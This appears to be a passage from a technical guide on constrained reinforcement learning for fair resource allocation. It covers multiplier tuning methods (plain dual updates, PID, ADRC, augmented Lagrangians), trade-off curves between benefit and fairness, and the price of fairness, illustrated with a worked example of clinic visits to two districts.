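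They tested the method on 320,120 records of reminders to collect a prescription, where the policy chose among 12 sending times. In the records, 73% of women and 69% of men responded. Optimising without a constraint raised the estimated response rates to 80% and 73%, widening the gap from 4 points to 7. With the constraint, the estimates were 79% and 75%, so both groups did better than in the records and the gap stayed at 4 points. The old system sent each message as soon as the medicine was ready, and the analysis treats those times as random. If the time a medicine becomes ready is related to how likely a patient is to collect it, the correction could be biased.

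On three other datasets, converted from classification problems, the method reduced the average gap in all 15 settings, but in six of those settings the gap on test data was still above the limit. A policy can satisfy a constraint according to the training estimates and still violate it for new people.

The estimate is least reliable for people the old policy rarely served. If the old policy visited them 1% of the time and the new policy would visit them 40% of the time, each recorded visit has a weight of 40, and a few unusual results can determine the estimate. If the old policy never visited them, the estimate depends entirely on the model's prediction. For more than two groups, Guo and colleagues apply the constraint at each step only to the pair with the largest estimated gap. This saves computation, but a small group with a noisy estimate will often be in that pair by chance.

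The method also doesn't extend easily to long processes, because the weights for successive decisions multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten actions, the final weight is 1,024. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses separate critics. As a precaution, it biases the reward critic towards low values and the cost critic towards high values for actions that differ from the recorded ones. For fairness, this has the same drawback as taking the maximum of twin critics, because the records don't contain examples of serving a long-neglected group.

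### The same multiplier in PPO and TD3

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from the current policy's latest runs and limits how far each update can move the policy. It uses an *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. A Lagrangian version estimates one advantage for reward, A_r, and one for unfairness, A_g, and combines them. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a set of safe-learning programs, gives the formula as

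A = (A_r − λA_g) / (1 + λ).

At the fair clinic policy, a visit to A has a reward advantage of 1.0 − 0.84 = 0.16 and a fairness advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. At λ = 0.4, the combined advantage is zero for both A and B, so PPO's updates don't favor moving away from the fair policy. But they don't correct drift either, because this version usually has no entropy bonus.

PPO makes the dual update easier because each round of training starts with fresh runs, so the program can measure the violation directly and change λ once per round, as SafePO does. But PPO discards its data after each round, which is a drawback when data is hard to collect. Also, if the program rescales rewards and fairness signals separately, λ no longer gives the penalty per unit of violation in the original units of reward.

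TD3 is closer to SAC. Both have a replay pool and twin critics, but TD3's actor is deterministic, so the entropy terms and the temperature disappear and the actor minimises −Q + λF. Roy and colleagues found that their method also satisfied all its constraints with TD3, in a task with continuous movements. The clinic is harder for TD3 because, without an entropy bonus, the best policy switches abruptly between districts at λ = 0.4, even if the actor outputs a probability of visiting B. TD3 therefore suits decisions about amounts, such as dividing a budget with diminishing returns, better than choices about which group to serve.

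## Keeping the multiplier from oscillating or saturating

The clinic's multiplier settled within four updates because the policy adjusted fully to each value and the step size suited the temperature. Deep reinforcement learning often meets neither condition. The multiplier may then overshoot and swing back and forth, or get stuck at zero or at its upper limit.

### Why the price overshoots

Apart from clipping at zero, λ equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past violations. It rises while the policy breaks the limit, so it peaks just as the violation disappears. By then the penalty is too large, and it stays that way until enough slack has built up to bring λ down.

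Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the dual update is *integral control*, the engineering term for a rule that acts on an accumulated error. When they trained a simulated four-legged robot, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout, a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

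The same thing happens in the clinic if the actor changes B's share p gradually, at κ times the slope of the Lagrangian. Without an entropy bonus that slope is λ − 0.4, so

rate of change of p = κ(λ − 0.4)

rate of change of λ = η(0.4 − p).

Combining the two gives

p″ = −κη(p − 0.4),

where p″ is the acceleration of p. This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. B's share swings around 40% forever, however long training lasts.

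The entropy bonus acts as friction. Near p = 0.4 it adds the term −κ(α/0.24)p′, where p′ is the rate of change of p, and the swings die out. There is no overshoot at all if

η/κ ≤ (α/0.24)²/4,

which is 0.043 at α = 0.1 and 0.00043 at α = 0.01. Lowering the temperature tenfold means slowing the multiplier a hundredfold relative to the policy.

### Step-size limits when the policy responds fully

If the actor trains to completion after every change in λ and has no entropy term, the clinic flips between districts, as in the five-day cycle described earlier, and λ stays within a band of width η around 0.4. A smaller step size η narrows this band, but each district's share of visits still jumps between 0% and 100%. If a month passes between updates to λ, one district gets no visits that month.

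With entropy the response is gradual. Near p = 0.4, raising λ by one unit would raise B's share at a rate of 0.24/α. If λ is off its resting value by a small error e, the next violation is −(0.24/α)e, and the update leaves an error of

(1 − 0.24η/α)e.

The error shrinks only if the number in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires

η < 2α/0.24.

The limit on the step size η is 0.83 at α = 0.1 and 0.083 at α = 0.01. Below half the limit, λ approaches its resting value from one side. Between half the limit and the limit, λ overshoots but settles, as it did with the step of 0.5 in the previous section. Above the limit, it never settles. At α = 0.1 and η = 1, B's share eventually alternates between about 11% and 69%. These average exactly 40%, so a chart smoothed over many updates would make the policy look fair.

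The step of 0.5 is therefore safe at α = 0.1 but six times the limit at α = 0.01. If the program lowers the temperature during training, it should scale η in proportion to α.

In a real problem the slope is unknown, but the designer can estimate it by training at two nearby values of λ. In the previous section's clinic run, B's share rose from 35.5% to 40.8% as λ rose from 0.340 to 0.363. The slope is therefore about 2.3, so η should stay below 2/2.3, or 0.87.

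Delayed measurements lower the step-size limit further. If each update uses the violation from n updates earlier, the limit is multiplied by cos(nπ/(2n + 1)), so a delay of one update halves it. For a lender that updates λ every month but learns about defaults a year late, the limit would be about 16 times smaller, or 0.05 at the clinic's slope.

### Reading the logs

Logging λ alone isn't enough to tell these problems apart. The program should also record how much the current policy violates the constraint, measured on fresh runs, and the share of decisions that go to each group.

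| What the logs show | Likely cause | What to check or try |
|---|---|---|
| λ and the violation rise and fall, a quarter of a cycle apart | The policy responds late | Slow the multiplier or add a proportional term |
| The policy jumps between extremes while λ stays near one value | The best response is all-or-nothing, or η is above its limit | Reduce η, raise the temperature or add a quadratic penalty |
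| λ sits at its cap and the violation is constant | No policy can meet the limit, or the cap is too low | Train a policy on unfairness alone, ignoring reward |
| λ sits at its cap and the violation is still falling | The policy learns slowly | Hold λ fixed and keep training |
| λ sits at its cap and the fairness critic gives all actions nearly equal values | The fairness signal is too weak | Redesign or rescale the signal |
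| λ is zero and fresh runs meet the limit | The constraint is slack, perhaps because of the entropy bonus | Lower the temperature and see whether λ rises |
| λ is zero and fresh runs break the limit | The program measures the violation wrongly | Check signs, units, missing groups and old data |
| Two multipliers climb together while the policy hardly changes | Their constraints conflict | Compute the margin by which one policy can meet both |

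A cap on λ prevents runaway growth, but it has to be high enough. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a cap that is sufficient for its own method and useful more generally. The cap is Δ/σ, where σ is the margin by which some policy satisfies the limit and Δ is the most by which any policy's reward can exceed that policy's reward. This resembles the earlier bound on the optimal λ but doesn't require P*, the reward of the best fair policy. In the clinic example without entropy, the policy of always visiting B gives a cap of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. A cap of 0.3 would be too low. At α = 0.1, it would leave B with 27% of visits.

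A temporary obstacle can also drive λ up. Suppose λ is still being adjusted while the programme operates, and a flood closes the road to B for 100 days. With η = 0.1, λ rises by 4. When the road reopens, the clinic goes to B every day for about 67 days, because each visit lowers λ by only 0.06. Control engineers call this kind of build-up *windup* and try to prevent it. The health authority might want it here, since B gets its 40% over the 167 days, but A gets no visits for more than two months. A cap of 0.67 would end the catch-up period after about five days, and B would never recover most of the missed visits. The designer should therefore decide whether to cap λ by weighing B's missed visits against the long gap in A's service.

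### Constraints that pull in opposite directions

If the only constraints are budgets, refusing every request satisfies them all. Fairness constraints usually have no single action that satisfies them all, because a visit that helps one group meet its minimum may take service from another. Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints*, explain how this can make multipliers grow. Even with large multipliers, the action with the highest penalized reward may still violate one constraint while satisfying another by a wide margin.

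They nevertheless prove that the plain dual update keeps the multipliers bounded with high probability, without a cap. The bound is inversely proportional to the *feasibility margin*, the largest amount by which a single policy can satisfy all the constraints at once. The total violation over T requests grows roughly as √T, so the average violation per request shrinks towards zero. Their setting resembles allocation in that requests arrive one at a time and compete for a limited budget. But the decision-maker sees each option's exact reward and costs before choosing, and today's decisions don't affect who applies tomorrow. The result therefore doesn't cover a lender whose decisions change its pool of applicants.

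The clinic shows why the margin matters. Suppose B must get at least 40% of visits and A at least 55%. Any p between 0.40 and 0.45 satisfies both rules, so the margin is 0.025. While both multipliers are positive, one update changes their sum by

η[(0.4 − p) + (0.55 − (1 − p))] = −0.05η,

whatever the policy does. If an earlier, stricter pair of rules had driven both multipliers to 5, they would need about 1,900 updates at η = 0.1 to come back down. If A's minimum were 65%, no policy could satisfy both rules, and the sum would rise by 0.05η at every update. The policy might look stable throughout, because it responds only to the difference between the two multipliers.

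A limit on the gap between two groups has the same structure. Each update lowers the sum of its two multipliers by 2εη, unless a multiplier is clipped at zero. If the tolerance ε is zero, the sum can never fall, and it rises whenever noise pushes a multiplier into the clip. This is harmless by itself, but if the program divides the actor's loss by one plus the sum, the policy learns more and more slowly, which a small positive ε prevents.

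### Slowing the multiplier

The oldest remedy is Borkar's, which updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy. Convergence proofs for Lagrangian actor-critic methods generally depend on this difference in speed. But Stooke and colleagues observe that the policy may then break the constraint for many iterations before the penalty takes full effect.

Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the policy's learning rate instead. A large λ makes the Lagrangian steeper, so a step that suits a low price may be too big at a high one. In a test with a simulated car, a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when they fixed λ at 1, but worse when they fixed it at 5. They therefore set the rate to

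H₁/(λ + H₂) or H₁/(λ + H₂)²,

where H₁ and H₂ are constants that the user chooses, with different values for each formula. With their settings for the first formula, the rate falls from 0.00033 at λ = 0 to 0.000125 at λ = 5.

Chen and colleagues tested both formulas on four tasks in which a ball or a car had to run or circle while keeping costs under 10. With PPO, both formulas did better than every constant learning rate on the circling tasks and about as well as the best constant rate on the running tasks. All of these comparisons used the PID rule described below for the multiplier, so the gain comes from the policy's learning rate.

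They also varied the rates over a twentyfold range on the car's running task. Returns averaged 529 and 531 with the two formulas and 514 with constant rates. The returns with the formulas also varied much less from setting to setting, which makes the learning rate easier to choose. But the formulas didn't make the policy safer. Costs averaged 11.0 and 9.9 with the formulas and 9.0 with constant rates, so the first formula exceeded the limit on average.

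Dividing the actor's loss by 1 + λ has a similar effect under plain gradient descent. Many programs use the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels any constant scaling of the loss, so changing the learning rate itself is more effective there.

### PID control

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the integral rule. At each update the program computes the violation Δ, its running sum I (clipped at zero) and the rise in unfairness since the last update, D, which is zero if unfairness fell. It then sets

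λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the plain dual update with step size K_I. The proportional term K_P Δ responds to the current violation and vanishes with it. The derivative term K_D D raises the multiplier while unfairness is growing, even if unfairness is still below the limit. The integral term is necessary because without it the multiplier would drop to zero whenever the policy met the limit exactly.

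In the clinic with a gradually changing policy, the proportional term adds −κK_P p′ to the spring equation. That is friction, so B's share settles at 40% even without an entropy bonus. But if the policy responds fully to each price, the same term makes things worse. The stability condition becomes

K_I + 2K_P < 2α/0.24.

At α = 0.1, λ settles with a step of 0.5 and no proportional term. Adding K_P = 0.2 raises the left side of the inequality to 0.9, above the limit of 0.83, and λ oscillates. A proportional term therefore helps when the policy lags behind λ, but can cause oscillation when the policy has time to catch up.

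Stooke and colleagues tested the rule with PPO in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals or buttons among hazards. With the plain update, raising K_I made the oscillations faster and smaller until they disappeared, but the robots then earned less reward. At K_I = 0.1 the multiplier jumped between extremes in response to noise. On a task with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 50, adding K_P = 0.25 or 1 removed most of the oscillation for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. On four tasks with three kinds of robot, the proportional term reduced total violations during training for nearly every K_I below 0.1. The derivative term prevented the initial overshoot in a button-pressing task.

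These three gains depend on the units of health benefit. If the clinic measured benefit in hundredths of a unit, the right λ would be 40 instead of 0.4, and all three gains would have to be 100 times larger. Stooke and colleagues solve this by multiplying the fairness gradient by the ratio of the benefit gradient's length to the fairness gradient's length. With this scaling, training on one task was nearly identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. In the clinic, λ would then settle at 1 whatever the units, and the designer would have to multiply it by the ratio, which is 0.4 in the original units, to recover the unscaled multiplier.

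The derivative term, D, works poorly for allocation when one group is small. In the earlier example with 25 applicants from the small group, the measured gap had a standard error of 0.10. The difference between two such measurements has a standard error of 0.14, so D averages about 0.06 even if the policy never changes. The integral term can offset this bias when the constraint binds, but λ still jumps with each noisy measurement. Stooke and colleagues smooth both the proportional and derivative terms for this reason, though smoothing also delays them.

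### Augmented Lagrangians and multipliers for each state

An *augmented Lagrangian* adds a quadratic penalty, so the cost of breaking the limit grows with the size of the violation. For one constraint, the policy maximises

J(π) − [max(0, λ + ρ(G(π) − d))² − λ²] / (2ρ),

where ρ is the strength of the penalty, and the multiplier update is

λ ← max(0, λ + ρ(G(π) − d)).

For the clinic without entropy, the best share is p = 0.4 + (λ − 0.4)/ρ when this lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 2 and λ starting at 0, the clinic first chooses p = 0.2. The violation of 0.2 raises λ to 0.4, and the next policy visits B exactly 40% of the time. Because the maximiser is unique, the recovery problem also disappears.

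The square of an average isn't a sum of daily signals, so in practice the actor uses an ordinary penalty with weight max(0, λ + ρ(G − d)), which is λ plus a term proportional to G − d, with a floor of zero. The program has to recompute this weight as the policy changes. If it uses an old estimate of G and lets the actor train to completion, the all-or-nothing response returns.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea to a constraint on every state. A neural network outputs a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state s. If F(s) is the expected future cost from that state minus its limit, the target for the network is

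max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)).

Earlier methods moved the multiplier network's weights directly along the violation. Because the network generalises, an overshoot in one state then spread to similar states. SAC-ALaM instead fits the network to the target by regression, taking five small steps after every 200 policy updates. It raises ρ by 1% whenever the average violation exceeds 1/ρ, and caps ρ at 5.

The experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of four million steps each. SAC-ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost, and its learning curves oscillated less than those of SAC with a single multiplier or an ordinary multiplier network. Replacing the regression with direct gradient steps brought back some oscillation.

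In allocation, using a separate multiplier for each state enforces a stricter rule than group fairness usually requires. If the clinic's state includes the season, B might have to get its 40% in winter as well as over the year. Some programmes may want this, but it is impossible if snow closes the road. The convergence proof also assumes that reward is concave in the policy, which isn't true in the two-dose vaccine example.

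### Disturbance-rejection control

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering method that estimates everything unknown about a system as one combined disturbance and cancels it. They also replace the fixed limit d with a moving target r(t), which starts at the policy's current cost and falls smoothly to d. If e is the current cost minus the target, the multiplier is

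λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)e + (k₂ + ω)e′ + ωk₁∫e dt − r″,

where k₁ and k₂ are gains, ω sets how quickly the disturbance estimate adapts, e′ is the rate of change of e and r″ is the acceleration of the target. The program estimates a lower bound for ω from changes in the measured cost. As printed, the underlying model has the multiplier pushing costs up, but the update rule follows correctly if one reverses that sign.

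Apart from the last term, this is PID control of the distance to a moving target, with gains that depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues' ablation is consistent with that interpretation. On a race-car task with PPO, the policy exceeded the limit during 84% of training with the plain update, 79% with PID and 33% with the full method. Removing the moving target from the full method raised this to 65%, and removing the automatic choice of ω raised it to 54%.

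The improvement varied with the learning algorithm. The following are the percentages of training that broke the limit in a larger comparison:

| Task and algorithm | Plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race car, PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| Race car, TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| Race car, DDPG | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| Race car, TD3 | 75 | 73 | 71 |
| Pushing, DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| Pushing, TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 |

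Like SAC, DDPG and TD3 learn from stored experience, and neither PID nor ADRC helped them much on the race-car task. The method also still needs tuning. With PPO, raising k₁ from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate from 20% to 70%.

A moving target is easy to use in allocation. A designer could start B's minimum at 10% of visits and raise it to 40% during training. This gives the policy time to adapt and harms nobody in a simulator, but in a live programme it would mean planning for several months of unequal service.

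### Structural dual adaptation

Solving for the best multiplier at every update, instead of accumulating it slowly, doesn't give a useful value for a fixed policy. The best multiplier is zero if the policy meets the constraint and infinite if it doesn't, as Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) note in *Sauté RL*.

Yu and colleagues smooth out this jump. After each batch of runs, their method, SDLA, picks the λ between 0 and a cap that minimises

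τ log(average of exp((R − λC)/τ)) + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β).

R and C are the reward and cost of a single run, c is the average cost, and τ and β are constants. Fifteen rounds of a simple interval search find the minimum. Unless λ is at zero or the cap, it satisfies

λ = β(c + m − d),

where m is another average of the runs' costs, with more weight on runs that have a high reward after the penalty. If all runs cost the same, m equals c, and the penalty starts once the cost passes half the limit. Much of the method's caution comes from this early start.

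On two simulated walking tasks with PPO and a cost limit of 25, SDLA reduced the share of training updates over the limit from 39% to 7% on the first and from 42% to 13% on the second. Its multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as the plain one, so a steady policy doesn't require a smooth multiplier. A version with a fixed early start at half the limit still exceeded the limit in 25% of updates on the first task, so the early start explains only part of the gain. With SAC, SDLA kept the average cost under the limit on all five tasks, while the plain multiplier exceeded it on three. On HASARD, a set of 18 vision-based settings, SDLA was the only method to meet every budget on average. For that comparison, Yu and colleagues used five runs of SDLA per setting and archived runs of the other methods, usually three per setting.

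The method may transfer badly to fairness because it has no memory. In the clinic at α = 0.1, if unfairness is A's share of visits over a long run, c and m are nearly equal and λ = β(2c − 0.6). With Yu and colleagues' default of β = 0.1, λ can't exceed 0.14, but the clinic needs 0.36, so B gets only 6% of visits. If the program instead uses discounted sums with γ = 0.99, which are about 100 times larger, B gets about 67%. A plain dual update with a small enough step size gives B 40% in either case, because it keeps adjusting λ until the violation is gone.

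Yu and colleagues prove that SDLA finds the best policy if β equals the optimal price divided by m. For the clinic, this β is 0.6, but a designer who already knew the optimal price wouldn't need the method. Even with β set to 0.6, a policy that responded fully would multiply each small error in λ by 2.9, and their convergence theorem requires this factor to be below 1. The clinic would need a temperature above about 0.24 to meet that requirement.

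### How far the robot results apply to allocation

The evidence for PID is mixed even in robotics. In the archived HASARD runs, PPO with PID earned more reward than PPO with a plain multiplier in all 18 settings and exceeded the budget by at most 5%. But *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* cites Spoor and colleagues (discussed in the next section) for the view that PID often fails to beat plain gradient ascent. In the paper's own tests with SAC, PID reduced the oscillations somewhat but often lowered the return.

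Most of these studies also count violations during training, which matters when each one could damage a robot. If an agency trains its policy in a simulator, only the final policy affects anyone, and a method that halves violations during training may not produce a fairer one. The counts matter if the agency keeps training the policy after deployment. It would then also have to deal with delayed outcomes and small groups, which the robot tasks don't have.

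For an allocation policy trained with SAC, a reasonable start is a plain multiplier with a fixed temperature and a step size based on the measured slope. If the policy still lags behind the multiplier, a small proportional term is worth trying next. If the policy jumps between groups while the multiplier stays nearly constant, a quadratic penalty is more likely to help, provided the program can measure unfairness often enough.

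## Choosing the fairness limit and checking the trained policy

The methods described so far take the fairness limit as given. To choose the limit sensibly, a designer needs the *trade-off curve*, which gives the best reward any policy can reach at each level of unfairness.

The clinic's curve has so far been a single straight line, so a little weather makes it more realistic. Suppose half of all days are dry. A visit to B yields 0.8 units of health benefit on a dry day and 0.4 on a wet one, which still averages 0.6, while a visit to A always yields 1.0. Moving a visit from A to B therefore costs 0.2 units on a dry day and 0.6 on a wet day, and the best policy uses up the dry days first:

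| B's share of visits | Best policy | Daily benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Always A | 1.00 |
| 40% | B on 80% of dry days | 0.92 |
| 50% | B on every dry day | 0.90 |
| 60% | B on every dry day and 20% of wet days | 0.84 |
| 100% | Always B | 0.60 |

The curve consists of two straight stretches that meet at 50%.

### Tracing the curve

The easiest way to trace a curve is to train one policy at each of several fixed values of the multiplier λ and plot the results. This requires no tuning of a dual update, and the runs can go in parallel. But for the clinic, without an entropy bonus, the best policy is "always A" when λ is below 0.2, "B on every dry day" between 0.2 and 0.6, and "always B" above 0.6. A sweep of 25 multipliers from 0.1 to 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, would find these policies 4, 6 and 15 times. It would find no policy between 0% and 50% for a health authority that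 wanted 40%.

This is typical of small problems. Luo and Pappas (2026) prove in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that when there are finitely many states and actions, and long-run averages don't depend on the starting state, the curve is made of straight segments. Each corner is a deterministic policy, and neighbouring corners differ in only one state. Policies on the segment between them need to randomize only in that state. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) describes a similar geometry for discounted returns.

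If one knows two neighbouring corners, the stretch between them needs no more training. Let ν₁ and ν₂ be the fractions of time that the two policies spend in the state where they differ. To get a return with weight b on policy 1 and 1 − b on policy 2, follow policy 1 in that state with probability

bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂).

The clinic can't change the weather, so ν₁ = ν₂ and the probability is b. If policy 1 spent half its time in the state and policy 2 spent a quarter, the probability needed to reach the midpoint would be 2/3. Two separately trained neural networks will usually differ in many states, so this shortcut is mostly useful for problems small enough to solve exactly.

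A finer grid of multipliers doesn't solve the recovery problem, because even the one value that selects a straight stretch leaves the choice of point on it to chance. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with an entropy bonus like SAC's. At α = 0.1, a multiplier of about 0.31 gives B 40% of visits. The benefit is then 0.91 instead of 0.92, because the bonus also sends the clinic to B on a few wet days. In the paper's tests on a simulated hopping robot, a stronger bonus made training faster and steadier, but the strongest one lowered final performance.

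Sweeping limits instead lets the designer choose where the points fall on the trade-off curve. The designer trains one policy for a minimum of 10%, another for 20% and so on, letting λ adjust in each run. This takes more care because every run can oscillate, and on a straight stretch of the curve it still needs one of the earlier remedies for the recovery problem.

Where the curve bends inward, neither sweep works. Suppose the clinic must adopt one of three permanent plans and may not randomise between them:

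| Plan | B's share | Daily benefit | Score with λ per unit of B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 + 0.5λ |
| Always B | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 + λ |

The shared plan beats "always A" only if λ is above 0.5, and it beats "always B" only if λ is below 0.3, so no multiplier selects it. A Lagrangian with a learned multiplier has the same problem, because it maximises a weighted sum at any moment. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes constrained methods in general as linear weighting with weights that change during training.

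The zero-gap proof showed that dents like this shouldn't occur if unfairness is a return and the policy may randomise freely. A dent in a measured curve therefore suggests a restriction on the policy, a nonlinear fairness measure or poor training.

If the trade-off curve really does have a dent, a different score can find the plans inside it. A *Tchebycheff* score is the largest weighted shortfall of any objective from its own best value, and the best plan is the one with the lowest score. If shortfalls in benefit count double, the score is 1 for "always A", 0.8 for "always B" and 0.5 for the shared plan, so the shared plan wins. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested 11 weight settings on a treasure-hunting game with an inward-bending curve, and both linear and Tchebycheff scores left large gaps. An algorithm that kept a whole set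 of undominated solutions missed only one. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for allocation problems, found that a smoothed Tchebycheff score was the most robust of the scores it tried on strongly inward-bending curves.

### Reading the slope

The zero-gap proof also showed that the slope of the trade-off curve at a given limit is the optimal multiplier. Economists call this multiplier a *shadow price*, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines as the rate at which the best value would improve if the constraint were relaxed. When B's minimum at the clinic is 40%, λ is 0.2, so raising the minimum to 41% lowers the best value by 0.002 units a day.

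*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that this prediction holds only for small changes. Raising the minimum from 40% to 70% would reduce the benefit by 0.14 units, more than twice the 0.06 that λ = 0.2 predicts. At a corner, even the effect of a small change is ambiguous. With a 50% minimum, every λ between 0.2 and 0.6 is optimal. Loosening the rule gains benefit at a rate of 0.2 and tightening it loses benefit at a rate of 0.6, but the training log will contain only one value of λ.

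An entropy bonus distorts this reading. In the sweep above, the multiplier at 40% was 0.31, although the true slope is 0.2. A safer estimate of the slope comes from training policies at two nearby limits and dividing the difference in their rewards by the difference in their unfairness.

If the authority has no firm view, the corner of the curve is a reasonable starting point for the limit, because each point added to B's share beyond 50% loses three times as much efficiency as each point before it. But the curve measures only the efficiency lost by serving B, not what B is owed. An authority that always stops where the curve steepens will give the least to the groups that are hardest to reach, and those are often the groups the rule was meant to protect.

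### A full sweep on eight safety tasks

In a study published in October 2025 and revised in March 2026, Spoor and colleagues traced curves for eight standard robot tasks. In four of them, a small robot had to circle, reach goals, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards. In the other four, legged robots had to run fast without exceeding a speed limit. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds for each multiplier. They measured return and cost over the last 5% of 35 million training steps.

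They then chose two cost limits per task and read off the multiplier λ at which the average cost crossed each limit. They compared this multiplier with two ways of learning λ, the plain gradient update and a PID update. This took 2,480 runs in total.

The shape of the curve differed between tasks. On the circling task, return fell steeply once the allowed cost dropped below about 20 but hardly changed above that. On the button task, the slope was roughly constant. For the one-legged hopper, the curve was steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The last stretch is suspicious because a concave curve can't become steeper as the limit loosens. It is more likely to come from incomplete training or the smoothing of noisy results than from the task itself.

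The best fixed multiplier also varied with the task and the limit. At a limit of 25, it ranged from 0.73 for the pushing task to 4.33 for the button task. At a limit of 10, it was 2.24 for the pushing task. Spoor and colleagues rescaled the gradients as Stooke and colleagues did, so these multipliers are comparable between tasks but don't show how much return changes per unit change in the limit.

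No way of setting the multiplier was best throughout. The following counts cover the 16 combinations of task and limit, where "best" means the highest average return among those whose average cost met the limit:

| Multiplier | Best | Average cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 2 | 7 |
| Gradient update | 7 | 4 |
| PID update | 6 | 7 |

In the remaining case, reaching goals at a limit of 25, all three methods averaged above the limit. The fixed multiplier and the gradient update each averaged 25.5, and PID averaged 30.8.

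The fixed multiplier did surprisingly badly for a value chosen using 250 earlier runs. On the circling task with a limit of 25, its average cost was only 4.8. Spoor and colleagues attribute small departures from the curve to smoothing, and the costs varied a lot from seed to seed. PID also had only one setting of its gains, with no derivative term, so it might win more often with better tuning.

An average cost can hide large differences between seeds. The fixed multiplier counts as best for the simulated cheetah at a cost limit of 400, with an average cost of 284, but the standard deviation across seeds was 428. Averaging over the last stretch of training can also hide oscillation.

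These are safety tasks, and nearly all the policies were trained with PPO. The only SAC result is preliminary and comes from the circling task, with 15 fixed multipliers and five seeds. SAC's curve had a different shape from PPO's, and PPO achieved the better trade-off. One task is too few to rank the algorithms, and SAC's temperature was almost zero, so the result is weak evidence about SAC with a useful entropy bonus. Spoor and colleagues advise testing a method at several limits, including at least one where the curve is steep and one where it is flat, and this advice still applies to allocation.

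### The price of fairness, now and later

People often summarize the whole curve with a single number, the price of fairness. Jabbari and Wang define it as the largest share of the best utility that can be lost to a fairness rule in any version of a problem. In the clinic example with wet and dry days, a 40% minimum has a price of 1 − 0.92/1.00 = 0.08. This ratio depends on what counts as zero utility. If every working day also produced 1 unit of benefit regardless of the district, the price would fall to 1 − 1.92/2.00 = 0.04, although the visits to B would still reduce benefit by 0.08 units per day. It is therefore best to report the loss in units of benefit too.

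In Jabbari and Wang's lending model, people with higher credit scores are more likely to repay. Repaying raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. The policy is fair if the groups' average scores after lending differ by no more than a set limit.

Over one round, the price of fairness (the share of profit the lender loses) can be close to 1. In a simplified version of the paper's example, everyone in group A repays and everyone in group B repays half the time. The lender gains or loses 1 per loan, and the borrower's score moves up or down by 1 point. Loans to B earn nothing on average and leave B's average score unchanged, so all profit comes from A, and every loan to A widens the gap. If A starts 0.01 points ahead and the permitted gap is 0.1, the lender can serve only 9% of A and loses 91% of its profit. The paper's proof sets the loss on a default at 1.1, which would let the lender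 raise B's scores slightly at no cost and cap the price at about 0.95. Setting the loss to 1 restores the result. The paper extends the result to nearly identical groups, provided the lender refuses people whom a loan would harm on average.

The price can almost vanish over many rounds. The lender keeps investing in everyone whose score is expected to rise, including people who lose it money at first. Their scores climb to the maximum, and they then become as profitable as anyone else. The early losses are finite, so they become negligible as the number of rounds grows.

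The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that nobody lends to people who are likely to lose from a loan and that A's lead comes from people who are worth lending to. In the version where scores change after every loan, those people must almost never default, and one success must cut a person's chance of failure by at least two-thirds. Another version drops these two conditions but gives each person many tries before the score changes. In both versions, the permitted gap must be wide enough to cover differences due to people who never get a loan, and the lender must be able to wait.

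Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that their model has no resource limit, so a loan to B never displaces one to A. This is the assumption that matters most for allocation. In the clinic, a visit to B always displaces one to A, and the price of fairness stays at 0.08 however long the programme lasts, unless visits to B change future needs.

They also simulated a million people over 100 rounds. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than a short-sighted policy and two policies with explicit fairness limits, even though the repayment curve broke one of the assumptions above. In the printed settings, a repaid loan earns 2 and adds 2 points to the borrower's score, while a default loses 2 and removes 14 points. A loan is then profitable above a 50% chance of repayment but helps the borrower's score only above 87.5%. This contradicts the paper's assumption that profitable loans are good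 for borrowers, so the simulation supports the theorem less than it appears to.

### Checking the trained policy

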